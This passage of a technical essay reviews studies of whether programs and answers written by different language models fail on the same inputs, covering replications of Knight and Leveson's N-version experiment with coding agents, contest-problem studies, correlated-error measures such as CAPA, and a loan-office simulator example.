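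The formulas also give averages over all the programs that could have been written, while the office has only two or three. Two versions may happen to fail on entirely different questions, as one pair did in the Hong Kong experiment. Eckhardt and Lee note that such a pair is consistent with their theory, just as two heads in two tosses do not prove that a coin is biased. But one such pair is not a good reason to expect the next pair from the same source to fail on different questions too.

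Another simplification is that the authors have no contact at all with each other. Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which one team finds a fault in the specification and the project managers send a correction to every team. If the correction is misleading, it can make the same mistake more likely in every version. *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software* (Salako, 2012) generalizes both models to include such shared influences.

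Using the models on a real job requires an estimate of θ(x), which takes many versions and the correct answer to x. Littlewood and colleagues considered this impractical for a new system because nobody would pay for so many programs. Language models have largely removed that obstacle. An office could now generate a hundred simulators, but it could count how many get a question wrong only if it already knows the answer.

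Researchers who test programs written by language models therefore usually start from a simpler baseline. If two programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests, and their failures are independent, they should fail about FᵢFⱼ/T tests together. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* and acknowledge that it assumes all tests are equally hard. To reduce the problem, they analyse ordinary tests and edge cases separately, though difficulty can still vary within each group. By Eckhardt and Lee's argument, even programs from unrelated authors would exceed the baseline when difficulty varies, so an excess doesn't prove that two language models have learned the same mistake. Better evidence comes from running the same tests on pairs of programs from one model and pairs from different models, and comparing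 how often each kind of pair fails together.

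## Do programs written by different language models fail on the same inputs?

In June 2026, members of a system safety mailing list discussed how cheaply language models can now write several versions of a program. Thomas (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, recalled Knight and Leveson's explanation that people with similar training make similar mistakes. He thought language models might share weaknesses in the same way, and he hoped for more research before anyone relied on the technique for safety. Within a month, one research group had published results from repeating Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, and another had published results from testing twelve models on 224 programming problems.

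### Knight and Leveson's task, given to coding agents

Ron and colleagues kept as much of the 1986 design as they could. They gave the agents the original specification, word for word, with the same 15 worked examples and a routine for comparing decimal numbers, but suggested no algorithm. A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that lets the model edit files, run programs and correct its mistakes. They used 23 agents, built from five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and 23 models. Each agent wrote the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust, for 69 attempts.

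As in the original experiment, a program had to pass 200 random test cases to be admitted, and 48 of the 69 attempts did. Most of the other 21 failed in obvious ways, with twelve producing no program in the required form and five crashing as soon as they started. Only four returned a wrong answer. The test was much less likely to catch rare faults. Many of the admitted programs failed on 419 inputs in a million, and a program with that failure rate has a 92% chance of passing 200 random cases.

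The researchers then ran the 48 programs on the same million random inputs. They counted failures as Knight and Leveson had, using a Python program they had checked with 82 tests as the oracle. Of the 48 agent-written programs, 27 never failed, compared with six of the 27 student programs. The agent-written programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, and the student programs on 702.

But the remaining failures coincided far more often than chance would explain. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed. Knight and Leveson's formula predicts 115 such inputs for independent programs with the same failure rates, a difference of 29 standard deviations.

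One bad program explains why this excess is only 3.7 times, compared with the students' tenfold excess. It failed on 10,469 inputs, more than all the others put together, and a program that fails so often will coincide with others by luck. It accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Without it, the formula predicts about 31. The observed number would stay the same, as the next paragraphs explain, so the excess would be about fourteenfold. The excess is also large within single languages. The 17 Rust programs had 419 coincident failures, where chance predicts about five, and the 13 Pascal programs also had 419, where chance predicts about three.

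The 18 Python programs also had 419. A reanalysis on Shape of Code gives slightly different counts, between 424 and 426 for each of the three languages, and finds no significant difference between them.

### The same 419 inputs

Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs in different languages to see whether they failed on the same inputs. They used a correlation called φ, which is 1 if two programs fail on exactly the same inputs and about 0 if their failures overlap no more than chance predicts. φ is undefined if either program never fails, which leaves 146 pairs. In 81 of these, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the harness helped only a little, as 55% of the pairs from different harnesses failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of the pairs from the same harness.

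Ron and colleagues report 429 coincident failures. That total and the results of their voting experiment would both be matched exactly if 18 of the 21 faulty programs, including the worst one, all failed on the same 419 inputs and two others both failed on another ten. Ron and colleagues do not describe this pattern; it is inferred from their published totals.

Most of the failures come from a geometric shortcut. Two of the 15 conditions in the specification ask whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program computes the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many of the agents' programs computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same unless the points form a triangle with an angle above 90 degrees, in which case the circumcircle is larger.

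The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5 whose diameter is the longest side of the triangle. But because they lie almost on a line, the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. When checking whether the points fit inside a circle of radius 6, a correct program returns "yes", while a program that takes the shortcut of using the circle through all three returns "no". The mistake rarely affects the final result, probably because a program checks many sets of three points, and a single set that really doesn't fit can determine the outcome of the condition anyway.

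This fault is particularly bad for a comparison, because two programs that both get a yes-or-no condition wrong give the same answer. An alarm that compared two programs whose only fault was the shortcut would not go off on any of the 419 inputs.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle fault came from a part that was hard rather than ambiguous. Whether three points fit inside a circle has only one right answer, but the agents used the wrong geometry to find it, much as Knight and Leveson's students had done with points on a line.

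Two other conditions are ambiguous. They test whether the angle formed by three points differs from 180 degrees by more than a small margin. A program can measure the inside angle and check whether it is below 180 degrees minus the margin, or measure the outside angle and check whether it is above 180 degrees plus the margin. In exact arithmetic, the two tests always agree. But the specification's comparison routine treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than a tiny fraction of their size, so its tolerance is slightly larger for larger numbers. In borderline cases, one test can therefore succeed while the other fails.

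The Gemini 3.1 Pro programs that failed here measured the angle the other way round from the reference program, which measured the inside angle, so every such difference counted against Gemini. If the reference program had used the other method, programs that measured the inside angle would have failed instead. A loan office's rules probably allow more differences of this kind than a specification that researchers have studied for forty years.

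The other faults were less widespread. For example, some programs measured the distance to a line segment where the specification meant the infinite line, and some didn't check whether a condition applied.

### How much did voting help?

Ron and colleagues also worked out how a majority vote would have performed for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. They present the results as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is worth using.

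| | One program | Vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Average without the worst program | 173 | 123 |
| Share that never failed | 56% | 68% |
| 95th percentile of failures | 429 | 419 |
| 99th percentile of failures | 6,004 | 419 |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

Most of the drop from 387 to 131 comes from the one very bad program, which the other two programs in a group outvote whenever it fails alone. Without that program, voting lowers the average only from 173 to 123, a reduction of 29% rather than 66%. The 123 depends on the arrangement of failures described above.

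Voting also explains fewer of the faultless groups than it seems to. Of the 11,844 groups that never failed, 10,296 contain at least two programs that never fail on their own, so the correct answer would win every vote whatever the third program did. Among the 7,000 groups in which two or three programs had faults, voting hid every fault in 1,548, or 22%.

On the 419 shared inputs, a majority vote of three programs barely helps. If 18 of the 48 programs fail on each one, a program picked at random is wrong 37.5% of the time and a vote of three is wrong 31% of the time. Larger votes would do better because most of the programs get these inputs right, and a vote of all 48 would be right on every input.

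The remaining benefit is mainly protection against an unlucky choice, which is useful to an office that cannot tell which program is the bad one. Someone who picked one of the 48 programs at random had a 2% chance of getting the one that failed 10,469 times, while no group of three failed more than 419 times.

The agents wrote more reliable programs than the students, but comparing two of the agents' programs would expose a smaller share of the remaining errors. When one student's program failed on an input, a second student's program, picked at random, also failed on it only about 2% of the time. For the agents' programs, the figure works out at about 15%, or 30% if the worst program is left out. These percentages depend almost entirely on one fault in one task, and a different task could give very different ones.

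None of Codex's 11 admitted programs ever failed, so in hindsight the best choice would have been to use Codex without voting. The acceptance test results did not point to Codex, however. All six of Cursor's programs passed the test, compared with 11 of Codex's 15, but some of Cursor's later failed in the main run.

Each agent wrote only one program in each language, so the experiment did not measure how similar two programs by the same agent would be. Without that comparison, there is no clear baseline for judging how much changing the model helped. The specification has also been public since the 1980s, and Ron and colleagues list overlapping training data as one possible reason for the shared failures.

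### Twelve models and 224 contest problems

Nogueira and colleagues used many more problems and several attempts per model, but far fewer tests per program. Their twelve models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, along with several smaller ones. Each model wrote programs in Python, C, C++, Java and Rust, in response to three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. The models made five attempts each at every combination of language and prompt, which comes to 900 programs per problem and about 200,000 in total.

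The researchers started with 1,651 programming-contest problems and removed those that most programs solved, those that most programs failed badly, and those with short solutions. Their results therefore cover only problems of moderate difficulty, on which partial failures are common. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and, on average, about 21 edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. The expected outputs came from human-written solutions, so a mistake common to all twelve models would still count as a failure.

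The researchers discarded about 41% of the programs because they failed at least one of three basic tests. Another 40% passed every test. The analysis of shared failures concerns the remaining 19%, which passed the basic tests but failed at least one other.

For each pair of faulty programs, Nogueira and colleagues compared the number of shared failures, O, with the baseline from the previous section, E = FᵢFⱼ/T, where the programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests. The overlap score is

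Z = (O − E) / √V, with V = FᵢFⱼ(T − Fᵢ)(T − Fⱼ) / (T²(T − 1)).

Here √V is the standard deviation of the number of shared failures under independence. Suppose two programs each fail three of ten tests. The expected number of shared failures by chance is 0.9, and V is 0.49. If the programs share one failure, the score is 0.14, close to what we would expect by chance. If they fail the same three tests, the score is 3. The formula accounts for how often each program fails, so two poor programs don't get a high score just for failing a lot.

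On ordinary tests, the average score was 2.04, and an average of 65.9% of pairs across all problems shared significantly more failures than chance predicts. On edge cases, the score rose to 3.39 and the share of pairs to 71.8%.

Part of this rise may reflect the larger number of edge cases. Two programs with identical failures always score √(T − 1), which is 3 for ten tests and about 4.5 for 21. More tests also make it easier for a given overlap to count as significant. The two averages therefore do not establish that programs fail together more on extreme inputs, though this is plausible.

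Uneven difficulty alone can push the score above zero, so comparing pairs of programs from the same model with pairs from different models is more informative. Same-model pairs scored 0.36 higher on ordinary tests and 0.78 higher on edge cases.

Some failures are therefore specific to one model, and using a second model avoids some of them, but most of the overlap in failures remains. Changing the prompting style made almost no difference (0.03). Changing the programming language made somewhat more difference, but less than changing the model.

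Some combinations of models worked much better than others. The average score was only 0.80 for programs by GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but 2.40 for programs by Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. In general, the stronger models failed on different tests from the rest. An office that wanted two generators could use measurements like these to choose them, if it had problems with known answers to test the models on.

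Comparing the code of two programs is a poor way to tell whether they fail on the same inputs. The researchers scored how similar the programs were in wording, structure and data flow, from 0 to 1. C++ programs by the same model averaged 0.76, and those by different models averaged 0.55. The difference was mostly in the wording, and programs that looked quite different still failed on the same tests.

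### Less than half of the possible gain

Nogueira and colleagues then simulated majority votes among three and five programs. A vote succeeded on a problem only if it produced the right output on every test. Single programs had an average reliability of 0.88. Votes of three raised it to 0.90, and votes of five to 0.91.

A small gain could mean either that the programs share their failures or that they have few failures left to remove. To separate the two, the researchers calculated how reliable a vote would be if its members kept their failure rates but failed independently. They define redundancy effectiveness as the actual gain divided by the gain that independence would allow:

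effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of its members).

For example, if a single program solves a problem 80% of the time, voting might raise that to 90% if the programs failed independently. If voting actually reaches 84%, it gains 4 of those 10 percentage points, so its effectiveness is 0.4. A value of 1 means that shared failures did not reduce the gain from voting, and 0 means that voting was no better than using one program.

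| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompting style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different prompting styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Votes among programs from one model achieved 0.27 of the possible gain. Mixing models raised this share to 0.44, and in votes of three it rose for all twelve models. The calculation assumes that all tests are equally hard, which exaggerates what a vote of real programs could achieve, so a share below 1 does not prove that the models learned the same mistakes. The difference between 0.27 and 0.44 is better evidence that programs from one model have more mistakes in common than programs from different models.

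GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest overlap and the highest effectiveness, at 0.59 for three programs and 0.69 for five. At the other extreme, five-program votes among programs by Ministral 3 and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder did worse than the individual programs did on average.

No combination of models beat the best single model. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. If the best model is known, adding a weaker one to the vote can lower reliability. However, finding the best model requires problems with known answers, and the model that does best on them may not do best on a new kind of task. A second model could still be used to flag possible errors without replacing the better program's answer, but Nogueira and colleagues did not measure how many errors this would catch.

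The figure of 0.88 for single programs is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that only about 68% of the programs that passed the basic tests also passed all the others. The researchers averaged by problem rather than by program, which may explain some of the difference. Until the rest is explained, the comparisons between groups are safer to rely on than the absolute levels.

### One mistake, many patterns of failure

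To find out why the programs failed, Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 faulty programs from fifteen problems. They chose mostly problems with the highest or lowest overlap scores.

Where the overlap was high, the common cause was easy to see. One problem could be solved with a short calculation, but many programs used a loop whose length grew with the input, so they ran out of time on the large tests. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models avoided it. On another problem, programs crashed because they reserved too much memory in the wrong place.

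Crashes and runs that never finish count in full towards the overlap scores, but nobody needs a second program to notice them. A loan office worries about dates that are plausible but wrong, and the study does not report how much of the overlap consists of such errors.

Programs that fail on different inputs can still share the same underlying fault. On a problem about finding connected values on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of them relied on overall quantities such as the size of the grid and ignored how the values were arranged, and each variant of this mistake caused failures on different inputs. In the talk *Revisiting Software Diversity with LLMs*, Campos (2026), one of the researchers, calls this an "illusion of diversity".

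That description is useful for finding out whether models reason differently. But comparing outputs can still catch errors when programs misunderstand a problem in the same way, if they fail on different inputs, because one will often be right when another is wrong. There may still be inputs on which they all fail, and a few dozen tests may miss them. Brilliant and colleagues had found the opposite case among the students' programs, where unrelated faults caused failures on the same inputs. Counting shared mistakes in the code is therefore not a reliable way to measure how often programs fail together.

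The researchers argue that contest problems are a best case for independent failures, because they are self-contained and have a single correct behaviour. Real specifications are vaguer, so several models could make the same wrong guess. This is a reasonable concern for simulators, but a large program also has many more places to go wrong than a contest solution, which could spread the failures out. The study cannot show which effect is stronger, and Campos names realistic problems as a next step.

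Some of the problems may also have been in the models' training data, since the collection dates from 2021. Nogueira and colleagues doubt that this explains the overlap, because a memorized correct solution would pass every test and be excluded from the analysis, and because the strongest models overlapped least with others. Their argument is weaker if the models memorized wrong solutions.

### Do stronger models still fail together?

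Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies, and Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models of the time, partly because of cost. Their finding that stronger models fail in more distinctive ways might suggest that shared failures will become less common as models improve.

A test of more powerful models gives some reason for doubt. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) had 18 frontier models write programs for 63 hard contest problems. A model failed a problem if its program failed any of the problem's tests, typically about 20. The best model solved 82.5% of the problems, and 92.1% were solved by at least one model. All 18 failed the other five. The models solved 45% of the problems on average. If 18 programs each had a 45% chance of success and failed independently, they would all fail together less than once in 40,000 problems.

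This estimate rests on only five problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 18%. The problems were also deliberately hard, and their difficulty alone would produce many joint failures. Some of these failures could be timeouts, and the programs may have failed on different tests or given different wrong outputs. Faulty tests are unlikely to have caused the joint failures, because Chen kept only problems for which an accepted human solution passed the same grader.

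Chen also compared the result with statistical models based on the correlation between pairs of language models. One that used only the average correlation predicted about a third as many joint failures. Another, fitted to every pair separately, came closer but still predicted only about 60% as many. This is possible because information about pairs does not determine how often a larger group fails together. Suppose three programs are each wrong on half of all questions, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter. There are two very different ways for this to happen:

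| Programs that are wrong | Share of questions, first case | Share of questions, second case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0% |
| Exactly one | 0% | 75% |
| Exactly two | 75% | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 25% |

Every pair looks independent in both cases, since both programs in a pair are wrong on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the questions. In the first case, at least one program is always right, so an alarm that compared all three would catch every error. In the second, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions, and the alarm would miss the ones where their wrong answers match. A loan office therefore can't work out how often three simulators will be wrong together from the pairwise scores in the earlier studies, and someone has to count those cases directly.

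*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) reports a differently designed experiment with more recent models. It describes a program that compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit and counted the objects that one listed as still in orbit and the other did not. Its count was 932, but a later check against each object's history found 220. The main error was treating every unrecognized status code as "still in orbit", including the code for a spacecraft that had docked with another.

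Rovai showed the faulty code to Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and asked each to write a second program as a check. In 72 of 75 trials, the new program also returned 932. Asking for an "independent" check did not help, and forbidding the model to reuse the code made little difference. Including the catalogue's own definitions of the codes did not help either, as 29 of the 30 programs written with them still returned 932. One of these programs had a comment correctly stating that an exploded object continues as debris, but it still made the same faulty comparison. Of the three programs that did not return 932, one failed to read the file properly and two stopped without giving a count. Only one of the 75 programs would have exposed the error.

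The experiment covers only one task and models from one company. It also doesn't measure how often separately written programs fail together, because the models had seen the faulty code. But it suggests that a second program is a weak check if the model writing it can read the first. At the loan office, an agent that found the existing simulator in the project folder might well copy the one-day constant into its own, and both programs would then give the same result for Sarah.

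## Why do similar language models make the same mistakes?

Rovai's models had seen the faulty code they repeated. The models in the two larger experiments worked from the specification alone, and many of their programs still failed on the same inputs. The loan office's response should depend on why the models share a mistake. If a rule is confusing, a second model will probably misread it too, and somebody should rewrite the rule. If two models share a mistake because one company trained both, the office can switch to another company's model. But if every company trained its models on the same misleading web pages, switching won't help much.

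Most of the evidence comes from exam-style questions rather than code, because public leaderboards already hold hundreds of models' answers to the same questions.

### The same wrong answer, more often than guessing predicts

Kim, Garg and colleagues used three datasets in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). The first, from a leaderboard run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, held 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. The second, from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. For the third, the researchers asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs themselves.

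For each pair of models, the researchers took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option. Agreement on right answers therefore didn't count. A Helm question has three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. Real pairs matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, random choices would match 12.7% of the time, and real pairs matched 42.3% of the time. Every Hugging Face pair matched more often than random choices would, as did 97.5% of the Helm pairs.

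When two Llama models from Meta were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. This is easy to explain, because one was apparently built on a close relative of the other. A model from Google and one from the company Writer matched more than 99.8% of the time when both were wrong, which was surprising because Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that connected the two.

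They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair adds to the match rate when the other features stay the same.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among wrong options | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Two models of average accuracy with no listed connection | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Added if the developer is the same | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if the base architecture is the same | 7.6 points | no data |

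On both leaderboards, agreement between unconnected models is about 27 points above the random figure. Sharing both a developer and an architecture adds only about 14 more points, so it can't be the main reason models agree. The résumé ratings show a similar pattern. The errors of two average models correlated at 0.65, and sharing a developer made no clear difference.

The 7.6 points for architecture also include the effect of shared training. Many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are versions of a released model, such as Llama, that somebody else has trained further. Two versions of the same model share everything it had already learned, as well as its network design.

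### Tempting wrong answers

Random choice is too easy a baseline to beat. Suppose that whenever a model misses a four-option question, it picks one tempting option 75% of the time and each of the other two 12.5% of the time. Two models with nothing in common except the question would then match with probability

0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 0.59,

which is nearly the whole Helm figure. People fall for tempting options too. Eckhardt and Lee's argument about hard inputs applies here to the choice of wrong answer, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

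The format of multiple-choice questions can also affect which mistakes models share, in ways that don't apply to code. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter, not the question, and it depended mostly on one very small model.

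Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a fairer baseline and newer models, including GPT-5.6. They gave 38 models ten sets of questions, five times each. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question match. Their score is

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected),

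where "observed" is how often both models give the same wrong answer, out of the cases where at least one is wrong. A score of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 is the maximum. Typical averages were around 0.14, so some excess survives the fairer baseline, but it is modest.

Even this score doesn't isolate the effect of shared training. The expected figure uses each model's overall error rate, so questions that are hard for every model still raise the score. But if all 38 models learned the same mistake from the same web pages, the other 36 models' answers also contain it, so the baseline removes it.

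### Why more accurate models agree more in their errors

Kim and colleagues also found that match rates rise with accuracy. The next table shows what their regression predicts for models from different developers. A strong model here is one standard deviation above average accuracy, and a weak one is one standard deviation below.

| Pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Two strong models | 45% | 74% |
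| One strong, one weak | 38% | 58% |
| Two weak models | 39% | 52% |

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, report the same trend with a different measure, CAPA. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. In its simplest form, for models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ and questions with r options,

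expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(r − 1),

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If they give the same answer 75% of the time, CAPA is 0.28. The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a model that splits 51–49 between two answers counts as close to one that splits 49–51.

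Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On both benchmarks, the more accurate groups had higher CAPA scores, and on one benchmark this held in all 14 subjects. A simpler measure that records only whether each answer is right or wrong also rose with accuracy. A third measure, which compares the models' probabilities without adjusting for accuracy, stayed flat.

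The trend may mean that the leading models are converging because companies train them in similar ways, or it may only reflect that stronger models are better at eliminating wrong options. A weak model often guesses, which scatters its wrong answers. A strong model can rule out the absurd options, and if two strong models are left with the same single wrong option, they will give the same answer whenever both are wrong.

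Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect. If the key is wrong on 2% of questions, two excellent models may both answer those questions correctly and be marked wrong. Such cases could make up to a fifth of the recorded errors of a model marked wrong on 10% of all questions, but at most 4% for a model marked wrong on half.

Goel and colleagues checked whether hard questions explain the trend. They found that similarity was about the same on easy and hard questions, with a slight rise on the hardest. This is reasonable evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. It doesn't rule out tempting wrong options, though, because CAPA's baseline also assumes that wrong answers spread evenly.

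### Why stronger models looked more distinctive in code

Nogueira and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their programming tests, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures.

Much of the conflict may come from which models the studies compared. CAPA's trend concerns strong models paired with equally strong ones, but in the programming study, most of a strong model's partners were weaker. The pair with the least overlap was GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose programs were fully correct 80% and 45% of the time, respectively, after the basic tests. The multiple-choice results in the table above are consistent with this explanation. A mixed pair, with one strong and one weak model, agrees much less than two strong models, and on Hugging Face slightly less than two weak ones. Mixed pairs also complement each other in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles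 for Code Generation and Repair* (2025), a study of ten models on three code benchmarks, where smaller models solved some problems that the large ones missed.

The overlap score also favours mixed pairs. Suppose a strong program fails one test out of ten, and a weak program fails five, including that one. The pair scores only 1, even though the weak program shares the strong program's only failure. Two programs that fail the same five tests score 3. A mixed pair can therefore look nearly independent even when comparing the two programs might miss all of the stronger one's errors.

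Another difference is that Kim and colleagues checked whether wrong answers matched, while the programming study counted any two failures on the same test. This can't explain the whole conflict, because Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose with accuracy even when they scored answers only as right or wrong.

Code could still be a special case. A program can go wrong in far more ways than a multiple-choice answer, and the few faults that a strong model leaves behind may be unique to that model. Researchers could test this by comparing strong models with each other, such as GPT-OSS with DeepSeek-V3.2, using programs that fail equal numbers of tests. Nogueira and colleagues have published their data, so somebody could do this now. Until then, the loan office has no good reason to assume that two models will fail on different questions just because both are leading models.

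### Architecture and later training

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which relate each word to the words before it. Mamba is a different design that keeps a running summary of the text. Goel and colleagues compared two Falcon3 models, one Mamba and one transformer, with two transformers of similar accuracy from other companies, Llama and Mistral. They compared the models before and after instruction tuning, which turns a raw model into an assistant by training it on example requests and responses.

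| CAPA score | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Before tuning, the two Falcon models were the most alike despite their different designs, which suggests that a common origin matters more than architecture. After tuning, every pair was more alike, and the Falcon transformer was more similar to competing models than to the other Falcon model. Across the 130 models, similarity also rose more steeply with accuracy among tuned models.

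Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have tuned their models on similar examples. That is plausible, but tuning may also make models better at answering in the expected format, and fewer off-format answers would raise agreement even if the models shared no tuning examples. The architecture comparison also uses only one Mamba family.

Later training can also narrow the range of answers that a single model gives. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, who found that the code a model wrote varied less than the code it had learned from. The narrowing was worse in models trained on human feedback, and changing the prompt or the randomness of the output did not fix it. This helps explain why several programs from one model are a poor check on each other. Narrowing leads different models to share errors only if they narrow towards the same answers.

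*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, argues that different language models give similar responses. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the responses reportedly fell into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They found that 80.5% of responses compared time to a river. The weaver came fourth, at 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket, and there were many rarer comparisons. Responses about time were also among the least varied of those for the twelve topics they tried.

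Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared responses to the same prompt with responses to unrelated prompts, which naturally look very different. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs passed the original threshold for near-identical text. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither team collected human responses, and most people may well pick the river too. Because a metaphor can't be wrong, the result concerns the range of answers and provides little evidence about errors.

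### Learning from another model's answers

Developers sometimes train one model on the output of another, a practice called distillation. A student model could learn its teacher's mistakes, and two students of the same teacher could learn the same ones.

An experiment that Goel and colleagues ran for a different purpose gives some direct evidence. Four small models labelled training examples for three larger ones, on 15 tasks with two possible answers each. For comparison, a second copy of each larger model learned from correct labels. On test questions that the small teacher got wrong and the correctly trained copy got right, the copy trained by the teacher was wrong 28% of the time. Its wrong answers always matched the teacher's, since there were only two possible answers. On questions that the teacher and the correctly trained copy both got right, the teacher-trained copy was wrong only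 about 3% of the time.

Some of that gap must come from difficulty, since small models tend to fail on harder questions. Retraining on a different half of the correctly labelled data also changed about a tenth of all answers. But the teacher also influenced its student towards right answers. When the teacher was right and the correctly trained copy was wrong, the student was right 42% of the time, compared with about 12% when both were wrong.

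This comes closest to a controlled experiment, because the larger model stayed the same while its labels changed. It shows that errors can probably pass from teacher to student on narrow tasks. Companies rarely publish enough about their training to determine how much of the overlap between commercial models arises this way.

### The same reading matter, or the same hard questions

Large models learn from much of the same public internet text, which is an obvious possible reason for their shared mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping text, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible reasons, but tests none of them. The correlation is also less striking because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an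 unlikely event happens, whatever they have read.

Models' rough estimates of quantities give somewhat better evidence. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that different models' average errors on the same question correlated at 0.60 to 0.69, after corrections for extreme values and the size of the quantity. On three of four datasets, averaging the answers of 14 or 15 models left their bias almost unchanged, whereas independent biases would have shrunk nearly fourfold. Errors were no more alike within a model family than across families, which suggests a cause common to all the models, possibly their training text or the questions themselves. Mistakes in the answer key played only a small part, since removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the shared error by about 5%.

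Models can also share an error because they all misread the question. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models estimated the effects of variables in a statistical model, and their errors correlated at more than 0.95. This was apparently in part because the models estimated how each variable relates to the outcome by itself, when the scoring required its effect with the other variables held fixed. Correcting for this lowered the correlation on real datasets, but not in an artificial test that randomized the data. Shared errors don't require ambiguity, though, since programs also failed together on the precisely specified contest problems that Nogueira and colleagues used.

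Researchers usually separate the effects of training from those of difficulty by adjusting for how hard each question is. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) does this for 62 tasks, and the average correlation within a group of frontier models it calls "ceiling models" falls only from 0.90 to 0.84. But such adjustments usually measure difficulty by how badly the models do. If every model has learned the same false belief, questions about it count as hard, and the adjustment removes some of the effect that researchers want to measure.

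Human answers would be a better baseline, because people learn from different sources. Knight and Leveson's task is a rare case with both human and AI answers. On the same specification, the coding agents' programs shared a larger fraction of their failures than the students' programs did, which hints that the difficulty of the task is not the only cause. But this evidence depends almost entirely on the circumcircle fault.

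None of these studies trained otherwise identical models on different text, so researchers can mostly only infer how much of the overlap comes from training data. Goel and colleagues call it an open problem to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable. Training one model on each half of the internet might not settle the question, because both halves would repeat the same popular misconceptions. Researchers could test a single mistake more directly by removing every text that confuses the circumcircle with the smallest enclosing circle, training a model on the rest, and checking whether its programs still contain the error.

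## Which wrong answers have AI-written simulators shared?

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 separately wrote six simulators of the loan process, apparently three each. All six passed the history check. If the manager had then used any of them to work out when a certain application would have closed under different odds at one decision, the result would have been the same time, about 44 hours too early.

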